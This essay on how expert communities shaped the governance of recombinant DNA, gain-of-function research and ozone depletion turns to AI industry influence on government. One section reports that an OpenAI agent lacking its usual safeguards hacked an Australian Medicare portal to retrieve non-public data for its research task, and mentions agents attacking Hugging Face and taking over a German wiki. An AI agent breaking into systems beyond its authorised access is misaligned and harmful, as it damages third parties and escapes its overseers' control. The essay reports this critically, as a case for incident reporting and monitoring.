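Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, and the first took place on the day the NIH released its guidelines. Harvard and MIT scientists disagreed publicly. The Nobel laureate George Wald and the biologist Ruth Hubbard opposed the laboratory, while Mark Ptashne, who wanted to work in it, said the risk was negligible.

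In July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, a halt it later extended, and appointed a review board of mostly non-scientists. Its members included a nurse, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote a critical history of the controversy. The board questioned experts on both sides for several months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council made the recommendations law in February.

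The board reached much the same conclusion as the NIH, though many biologists had feared that ordinary citizens would panic. Its rules applied to everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. Many biotechnology companies later set up in Cambridge, so the ordinance can't have discouraged them much. One board is a small sample, but it is evidence against the claim that only specialists could have made sensible rules.

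### The bills of 1977

Other cities and states began to consider their own rules, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to regulate recombinant DNA research in universities and companies, and would have let states and cities keep stricter rules. In the House, Representative Paul Rogers proposed leaving regulation to the health department and limiting local exceptions.

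The American Society for Microbiology led the scientists' lobbying. It was open to some legislation, but it wanted the health department in charge and national rules that overrode local ones. Universities also hired lobbyists. At another conference in June 1977, 137 scientists signed a letter warning Congress that the bills would hold back valuable research.

The scientists also brought new evidence. That June, specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. The chairman reported that they had agreed this strain could not be turned into an epidemic germ. Cohen then circulated the results of an experiment in which living bacteria joined DNA from different organisms, which suggested that recombinants might already form in nature. In September Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, citing new evidence.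 A revised House bill died in 1978.

The evidence was weaker than some of its users claimed. The historian Susan Wright examined the records of the Falmouth meeting for *Molecular Politics* (1994) and found that participants were less sure whether the strain could pass its new genes to wild bacteria. Critics thought the conditions in Cohen's experiment were artificial, and Kennedy changed his mind before the paper appeared in a journal. Cohen was still broadly right, since biologists now know that bacteria routinely pick up foreign DNA.

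Lobbying was only one reason the bills failed. Supporters of regulation disagreed about who should regulate and about local rules, and nobody had been hurt. According to Grace, Berg believes Congress lost interest in a ban because of the prospect of commercial products.

### Good judgment or a narrow agenda?

The favourable reading of this history is that experts noticed a possible danger early, paused, wrote strict rules and relaxed them as the evidence came in. The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially in January 1979 and did so several more times by 1982, the year American regulators approved insulin made by recombinant bacteria. By 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated and some had become high-school exercises. Few regulators have removed outdated rules so well. Scientists from other fields who had never been trained to handle microbes also learned basic safety from the guidelines.

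But the good outcome is little evidence that the precautions worked, because the danger turned out to be close to zero. Grace asks whether they would have worked against a real danger. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. That halves the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, it only delays the destruction by about a month. The scientists could have moved more experiments into stricter categories if the risks had looked worse, but Grace doubts they would have stopped a large part of their own field on suspicion alone.

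Wright and Krimsky dispute the other half of the favourable account. They argue that the biologists narrowed the subject to laboratory accidents, on which they were the experts, and so kept out both the public and statutory regulation. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Krimsky complained that participants considered only experiments they themselves wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. He also suspected that the organisers declined to publish a dissenting group's views at length because visible disagreement might invite outsiders to take control. Wright adds that the later relaxations of the rules owed more to commercial competition than to evidence. The NIH's main experiment on the risk, which tested whether bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA could infect mice, was published two months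 after the first large relaxation took effect, though officials may have known the results earlier.

Berg defended the exclusions by saying that the participants had no control over germ warfare and could not settle every ethical question in one week. That is reasonable for a single conference, but the subjects they left out mattered. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering to make bacteria resist antibiotics. American laboratory rules could not have stopped it. Neglecting commercial uses was more avoidable. Marken, in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, points out that the 1975 approach equated physical containment with safety, which does not work for crops and bacteria that people intend to release.

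Britain's experience shows that the American biologists could have accepted a statute. In 1978 Britain used its workplace safety law to require laboratories, including private ones, to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation. Trade unionists sat alongside scientists on the advisory committee. Britain still relaxed its rules at about the same time as the United States, so a binding law was compatible with flexible rules. The American biologists' fear that a law would freeze the restrictions was probably exaggerated, though Kennedy's commission might have moved more slowly than the British committee.

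The favourable reading is mostly right about laboratory safety. The critics are right about who made the decisions, and Grace agrees that avoiding legislation was a strong motive. The biologists shaped their regulator so thoroughly that the arrangement differed little from self-regulation, at least until 1978, when the health secretary, Joseph Califano, added more public members to the NIH's advisory committee.

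### Gain-of-function research

The system's hardest test was gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government issued new rules in February 2013, a month after the work resumed.

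This time the pause did not lead to agreement. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing such experiments on flu had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years. Even using Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure, the estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. They differ mainly because Lipsitch and Inglesby used the accident record of high-security laboratories in general, while Fouchier assumed that his own precautions greatly reduced the risk. No experiment like the one with the mice could settle this, because measuring how often such work starts a pandemic would mean letting pandemics happen.

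Without agreement among the experts, the policy kept changing:

| Date | American policy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause on new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Lifted in December 2017 |
| December 2017 | Health department panel reviews risky proposals before funding | Reviewed only a handful of projects |
| May 2024 | Wider reviews, due to start on 6 May 2025 | President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025 |
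| May 2025 | Executive order suspends federally funded work that might be dangerous | Deadline for a new policy passed in September 2025 |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research | Suspensions continue until agencies issue guidance |

The 2014 pause followed accidents in government laboratories, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax. The later changes followed the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory in Wuhan that had received American money. Reason (2025) quotes Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the new policy and was disappointed that it had not appeared on time.

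United States Government (2026) finally set out the ban in a policy dated 20 July. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it infects or recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of producing one, if it could do serious harm to society. Research with only the "potential" to produce one, meaning a likelihood that experts would call non-trivial, goes to an independent board, which should make its recommendation within 90 days. The difference between a non-trivial chance and a substantial one therefore determines whether the government reviews an experiment or bans it, but the policy does not quantify either. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

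The policy also exempts most work done only on computers, even if it involves designing new pathogens, though a group of officials will monitor the combination of AI and biology. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, while another gives them 180. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November, and news coverage up to then mentioned no guidance.

Fifty years after the first guidelines, the federal government still controls this research mainly through its grants. According to the July policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would need a new statute. Institutions that take federal money for the life sciences must report such work even when it is privately funded, but the policy only "strongly" encourages everyone else to adopt similar checks. Jones Day (2026) noted in November that a working group would explore legislation. The 1977 bills would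 have covered private laboratories, so the biologists who fought them share some responsibility for this gap, though Congress has had decades to close it.

The original NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA lasted half a century without a statute, while gain-of-function policy changed five times in under twelve years, though both depended on grant conditions. Once recombinant DNA had proved fairly safe, hardly anyone with power wanted to abolish the guidelines, and the NIH could adjust them nearly 30 times without a public dispute. With gain-of-function research, each new administration could find reputable scientists who thought the existing rules were wrong.

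### Which experts did the government follow?

The two camps had moved closer together before Trump's order. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter control, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who had warned against impeding useful research, was also fairly positive about it. The government had narrowed an earlier proposal that had alarmed many researchers, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*.

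The 2026 ban satisfied neither Lipsitch nor Gronvall. Lipsitch said it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall thought its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). According to the same article, about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The microbiologists' society, which had led the lobbying in 1977, also objected. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research.

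Some experts were pleased. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson praised the ban on experiments like Fouchier's, which he had campaigned against for years, and the decision not to rely on a fixed list of pathogens. So the government did side with some scientists, the strictest ones, just as Truman had sided with the physicists who wanted the hydrogen bomb.

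## Why did ozone scientists succeed, and does their success generalise?

Specialists on dangerous pathogens never agreed about the risks, so each American government could follow the experts it preferred. The chemists who studied the ozone layer did come to agree, and they had unusual success. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the industrial chemicals that destroy ozone, and governments later tightened it until it ended nearly all production of them. Political scientists often cite the treaty as the best example of experts changing what governments want, but others give more credit to a chemical company, industry engineers or American self-interest.

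### Haas's theory of expert communities

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special journal issue, listed four things that members of an expert community share:

1. Values that give them a reason to act.
2. Beliefs about what causes a problem, and therefore about which policies would help.
3. Standards for judging evidence in their field.
4. A policy project to which they apply their expertise, presumably because they think it will make people better off.

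Economists as a whole share methods but not a policy aim, so Haas counted them as a profession, although Keynesian economists could be an expert community. An interest group has a policy aim, but its members need not agree about causes. Haas thought members of an expert community would leave the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would go on lobbying.

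Politicians turn to experts when they can't tell which policy serves their own interests. In an ordinary dispute over trade or territory, a government usually knows what it wants. When the problem is an invisible gas many miles up, officials may not know who will gain or lose from a ban, or who their allies will be. Haas added that often only a crisis makes them notice how little they understand. Experts can then explain the problem, rule out some policies and take jobs in the agencies that carry out the others. He conceded that politicians sometimes consult experts only to justify a decision or to put one off.

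### From a hypothesis to a ban on spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards. They were cheap, non-toxic and so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a repeating cycle:

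Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The loss matters because ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

American consumers reacted before their government did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency didn't have to wait for proof. The federal ban on most CFC aerosols was in force by October 1978, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*.

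The campaign then stalled, partly because of new science. After a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer, the EPA proposed wider controls in 1980. But the academy's reports of 1982 and 1983 suggested only 2 to 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate. The improved models still did not predict the ozone loss over Antarctica. *Learning about ozone depletion*, a review of the chemistry, uses this history to argue that scientific learning can mislead policymakers when observations are few and models are simple.

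### How the scientists' view became the American position

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on ozone but setting no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Nobody yet knew whether CFCs were responsible, but the ozone "hole" was the kind of shock Haas had in mind.

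UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* is a chart of the people Haas counted as members. The scientists include Molina, Rowland, Farman, Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute, Robert Watson of NASA, Michael McElroy and Steve Wofsy of Harvard, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who had suggested in 1973 that chlorine could destroy ozone. The chart also names two US State Department officials, John Negroponte and his deputy Richard Benedick, who became the chief American negotiator in 1985. The French version, *La communauté épistémique pour la protection de la couche d'ozone*, also shows Lee Thomas, head of the EPA, and Peter Usher of the UN Environment Programme.

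Ozone scientists turned the chemistry into a negotiating position in several steps, beginning with a joint assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. About 150 scientists from several countries worked on it for more than a year. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) calls such a common body of data the prerequisite for a political solution.

EPA officials then derived a target, saying that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating. To see why the cut had to be so large, suppose, using invented numbers, that the atmosphere already contains 15 years' worth of current emissions and that a CFC molecule survives there for 100 years on average. Each year natural processes remove 15 ÷ 100, or 15 per cent, of a year's emissions, and the other 85 per cent accumulates. If emissions were only frozen, chlorine would therefore keep rising for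 decades.

On 3 November 1986 the State Department adopted principles for the treaty that called for a freeze, then scheduled cuts leading to near-elimination, with regular reviews of the science. Pressure at home made the position more credible. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 to make it use its powers under the 1977 law, and senators introduced bills to restrict CFCs. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) notes that Benedick said yes when Senator John Chafee asked him in May 1987 whether Chafee's bills had helped in the negotiations.

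That spring, some members of the administration tried to reverse the position and have Benedick dismissed. They argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. After widespread ridicule, President Reagan decided in favour of strong controls. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

The membership list shows a weakness in Haas's theory. If the community includes the diplomats who wrote the negotiating position, it is true almost by definition that the community's view became that position. The claim that the scientists persuaded the diplomats is more informative, and Benedick's testimony supports it. He says that scientists had to leave their laboratories and work closely with negotiators, though he was describing his own success.

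Britain is harder for Haas to explain. British scientists discovered the ozone hole, but their government opposed strong controls and, according to Benedick, stopped funding the Antarctic mission for political reasons. American chemical companies paid for it instead. Company executives often served on European delegations, and the American negotiators once found an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Both sides of the Atlantic had good scientists, so European governments' closer ties to the companies probably explain much of the difference in policy.

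### DuPont changes sides

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It lobbied against regulation but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that its commercial interests later shaped the treaty.

The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices rose no faster than inflation for more than a decade. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding the research, because customers would not pay more while CFCs were available. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for them, and few smaller producers had the technology to compete. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance with environmentalists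 a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

These motives explain why DuPont could accept regulation, but not why it waited until 1986, since it had much the same commercial reasons in 1982. By 1986 both the threat of domestic regulation and the scientific case had returned. That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used models similar to those in the international assessment and concluded that growth in CFC production would significantly deplete ozone. In September an industry coalition that DuPont had helped to organise accepted international controls, and DuPont then announced its own change of policy. Haas counts the scientists' influence on DuPont as one of their main achievements, so the two explanations are partly compatible.

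DuPont also got a stricter treaty than it had wanted. The company had favoured a transition of 20 to 30 years, and even after Montreal it maintained that the science justified limiting production but not cutting it immediately. It changed its mind in March 1988, when a panel of scientists that included McFarland reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

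Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that ozone depletion had a mainly technological solution, which gave the companies that controlled the technology a central role. He accepts that government rules also forced companies to innovate. DuPont's history supports both points, because the company knew how to make substitutes but had little reason to develop them until governments acted.

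### What the industry engineers added

Before the treaty, advocates of deep cuts could not show that industry could make them. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson describes two studies of how far American CFC use could be cut. RAND put the limit at 25 per cent, whatever the price, and the National Academy of Sciences put it at 50 per cent. Expert opinions varied widely, but both studies strengthened the industry's claim that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous.

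Parson credits the treaty's technology assessment panel with ending this deadlock. Article 6 of the Protocol, as quoted by the United Nations, requires governments to reassess the controls starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from panels of experts. The technology panel relied heavily on engineers from companies that used CFCs. These engineers knew which uses they could replace, and they could challenge one another's excuses. In 1989 the panel concluded that industry could cut the main CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000. In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to end production by then.

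Engineers did not always help. The American society of heating and refrigeration engineers resisted controls for more than a decade and treated concern about CFCs as an attack on engineering (Saha, 2025). It still had doubts after DuPont had accepted the evidence. The panel's engineers probably behaved differently because the treaty had already made cuts certain, so their companies needed substitutes. Electronics firms, for instance, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's new chemicals.

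The panel began work after governments had signed the Protocol, so Parson's argument cannot explain why they signed, but it explains the later tightening much better than Haas's theory does. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), co-written by several people who helped build the treaty, describes a strategy of starting small and strengthening the controls over time. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90. Regular reviews also made mistakes easier to correct.

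### A bargain for the United States

Another explanation is that the United States supported the treaty because it expected to gain so much, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). This explanation doesn't depend on persuasive scientists or a cooperative company. Sunstein cites EPA estimates of $3,575 billion in American benefits by 2165, mainly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and $21 billion in costs, a ratio of about 170 to 1. If the United States had acted alone, its estimated benefits would have been $1,373 billion, still about 65 times the costs.

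The EPA published these figures after the negotiations, but President Reagan's economic advisers had already concluded in 1987 that the benefits far exceeded the costs. This probably helped Benedick's side inside the administration. Still, the estimates depended on the scientists' work, because without the link between CFCs and ozone the estimated benefits would have been zero. National interest also doesn't explain why European governments resisted for longer, since their citizens were at risk of skin cancer too.

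### Climate change: more agreement, less action

Climate policy shows that agreement among experts is not enough. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science regularly. Benedick says he had proposed such a body in 1987, based on the ozone assessments. Some officials who usually opposed environmental rules liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. The IPCC still built a strong consensus that human activity is warming the planet, but global emissions kept rising for decades. The United States signed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and has twice withdrawn from the 2015 Paris Agreement.

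The negotiators in Montreal had weaker evidence than this. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone outside the polar regions, and many scientists thought the Antarctic hole might have a natural cause. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) rejects the idea that science drives policy or that scientists must speak with one voice, and this comparison gives that view some support. Public alarm does not explain the difference either. According to Dialogue Earth, fewer than half of Americans expressed "serious concern" about ozone around the time of the treaty, no more than have worried about the climate in recent years.

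The economics differed much more. CFCs were a tiny part of the price of the products that contained them. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs (both figures are invented), a substitute costing seven times as much would add $12, or 2 per cent. Fossil fuels heat homes, move goods and generate electricity, so a steep rise in their price affects almost everyone. Sunstein cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Later estimates of climate damage are often much higher, but an American politician in 1997 could not expect Kyoto to bring anything like the return on CFC controls.

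Maxwell and Briscoe describe the costs of climate policy as concentrated, because coal and oil producers would lose most. Consumers would also pay, but the costs to some companies would be very large. DuPont could sell a new refrigerant to the same customers, but a coal company had no comparable replacement for coal. Fossil-fuel companies therefore had more reason than DuPont to fund organised opposition, and they found allies among workers and motorists.

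Another difference, according to Parson, is that climate policymakers ignored the example of the ozone treaty's technology panel. A similar panel might have helped particular industries, such as steel or cement, but it would have had a harder task across the whole economy, where companies often disagreed about whether to cut emissions at all.

### Which conditions mattered?

A third case, methyl bromide, comes from the ozone treaty itself. Farmers used this pesticide to sterilise soil, especially for strawberries, but it destroys ozone. Governments agreed in 1997 that rich countries would stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses. The United States then obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and some Californian strawberry growers used the chemical until 2016.

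| Condition | CFCs | Methyl bromide | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | Incomplete in 1987, strong by 1988 | Strong that it destroys ozone | Strong |
| Measured harm | Antarctic hole before the treaty; wider losses confirmed in 1988 | Ozone loss already measured | Warming already measured |
| Producers | A few large companies | A few companies | Many, including governments |
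| Substitutes | Sold largely by the same producers | Less convenient for some crops | Costly at first, often from other companies |
| Result | Nearly complete phase-out | Phase-out with long delays | Slow and incomplete cuts |

The comparison best supports the importance of substitutes. Methyl bromide was covered by the same treaty and review system and also had few producers, but its users insisted that the alternatives were inadequate, and it stayed in use much longer. The falling cost of solar power and batteries has also made it easier to cut greenhouse gas emissions, even where climate policy is weak.

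Agreement among experts helps, as the gain-of-function dispute suggests, but the climate case shows that it is not enough. The agreement may not have to be complete, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had explained the ozone hole. Governments also did not need proof of widespread harm to adopt the first controls, just as biologists at Asilomar restricted experiments that had hurt nobody. However, scientists had measured ozone losses before the complete phase-out of CFCs, and that evidence may have been necessary for it.

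The idea that having few producers helped is closer to conjecture. A few companies are easier to monitor and negotiate with than many, but they can also organise more easily against regulation. CFCs and fossil fuels differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the number of producers. Frontier AI also has few producers, but none of them has a safer substitute that would become more profitable if governments restricted its current models.

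The claim that these conditions would work together elsewhere is also conjecture. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, and two of the cases come from the same treaty. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on expert communities consists of single case studies about scientists. Haas's ozone study draws on more than 35 interviews and many official documents, so it is good evidence of how one group influenced one treaty. To estimate how often such groups succeed, researchers would also have to study many groups that had similar expertise but failed.

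## Is influence over government independent of the AI companies?

British scientists discovered the ozone hole, yet for several years their government sided with the chemical companies. Having good experts did not make the government independent of the industry, and the same could happen with AI. Outsiders can influence officials without a developer's consent, but those officials may depend on developers for information about the models, campaign money, staff and ideas. The more they depend on developers, the less working through government differs from working through a company.

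### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards because OpenAI used it only internally. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

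| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
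| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

Some accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) confirms the month as June, although National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* gives 18 July. The Prime Minister said investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information.

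OpenAI found the breach while searching old training and test runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It waited about a month, then emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email.

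Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. California requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A similar rule in Australia would have produced a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email but still 69 days after the breach. To shorten the 54 days between the breach and its discovery, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents as they work.

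The government was partly to blame for its own ignorance. The agent had created a test file on a government server, so officials could have found the evidence themselves. They also took a day and a half to notice the email and nine days to tell their own AI Safety Institute. Better security and a staffed reporting desk would reduce this kind of dependence without any law on AI.

Only the developer has access to other facts. OpenAI told the inquiry it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents. CAISI's annual budget would pay for about 20 days of that search. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world, and none of their governments could easily check whether the list was complete.

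Governments can also get information from employees and reporters. Fortune (2026) describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Whistleblower protections like those in California's SB 53 therefore give governments access to some information that management does not control.

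OpenAI's silence about the breach delayed Australia's response by weeks, but once the government knew, it could decide how to respond without the company's permission. It set up a taskforce, questioned Kwon in public and began considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### How AI money enters elections

In the 2025–26 election cycle, American law limited a person's contributions to a candidate for Congress to $3,500 per election and banned companies from contributing to candidates. Super PACs, which two 2010 court rulings made possible, provide a way around these limits. A super PAC can take unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on advertisements for or against a candidate, provided it does not coordinate with any candidate. It must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A nonprofit in the same network can run advertisements about an issue without disclosing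 its donors.

The cryptocurrency industry showed how to use this system in 2024, when its super PAC, Fairshake, attacked critics and helped allies in both parties. Leading the Future copied the method for AI in August 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws.

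Public First formed a few months later to support candidates who favour stricter rules. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, names Public First's founders as two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Gold also reports that Meta started its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. WYSU (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying that "vast resources" had gone to opponents of regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the use of the money on elections. The condition may not matter much, because the network can spend the gift on public education and ask its other donors to pay for campaigns. Public First Action does not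 disclose those donors. Carson said they include employees of OpenAI and Google, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The article also says that both networks support some safeguards, such as protecting children online.

Voters could not always tell that an advertisement had anything to do with AI. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Texas candidate, a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won his primary.

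### What the money bought

A report carried by NDTV Profit gives each network's record after the election of 3 November:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the report appeared. The spending figures add up to at least $117 million, but Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The higher total probably includes some state campaigns, payments to other groups and overheads. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is also a frontier developer, spent more than $445 million on the election, far more than either total.

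The networks' most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the combined figure lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had observed that the industry's first attacks helped Bores, who was then far from the front of a crowded field.

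Bores finished second. The industry's supporters could claim to have kept an author of a state AI law out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The attacks on Bores also brought him attention and money, so nobody can say whether he would have done better or worse without them.

In the general election the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million at that stage, mainly on safe seats. Its largest gamble was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to help her, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network's candidates in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost, according to UA.News' *Two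 AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

The choice of safe seats can explain the 85 per cent success rate. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and 8 who have an even chance, and its money makes no difference to any of them. (The figures are invented.) It should still expect:

40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42 winners out of 48, or 88%

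Public First's lower rate may only mean that it backed candidates in harder races.

Win rates also don't measure influence after an election, when a donor may get a meeting even with a candidate who was never in danger of losing. Other politicians may keep quiet about AI because they saw what happened to Bores. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), published before the primary, an observer named White said that sending other politicians such a warning was one of the super PACs' main aims.

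The money also seems to have bought little loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. After the Bores race, Brockman faced protests from OpenAI's employees and dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Those employees may have done more to limit the industry's spending than any election law. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

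Public First presents a different problem for the claim of independence, because supporters of stricter AI rules relied partly on Anthropic and its chief executive to match the spending of another developer's president. Two of the candidates Public First helped to elect, Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, held their views on AI regulation before it supported them, so Anthropic did not buy those views. But if Anthropic's interests changed, supporters of stricter rules would have to find much of the money elsewhere.

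### What voters said

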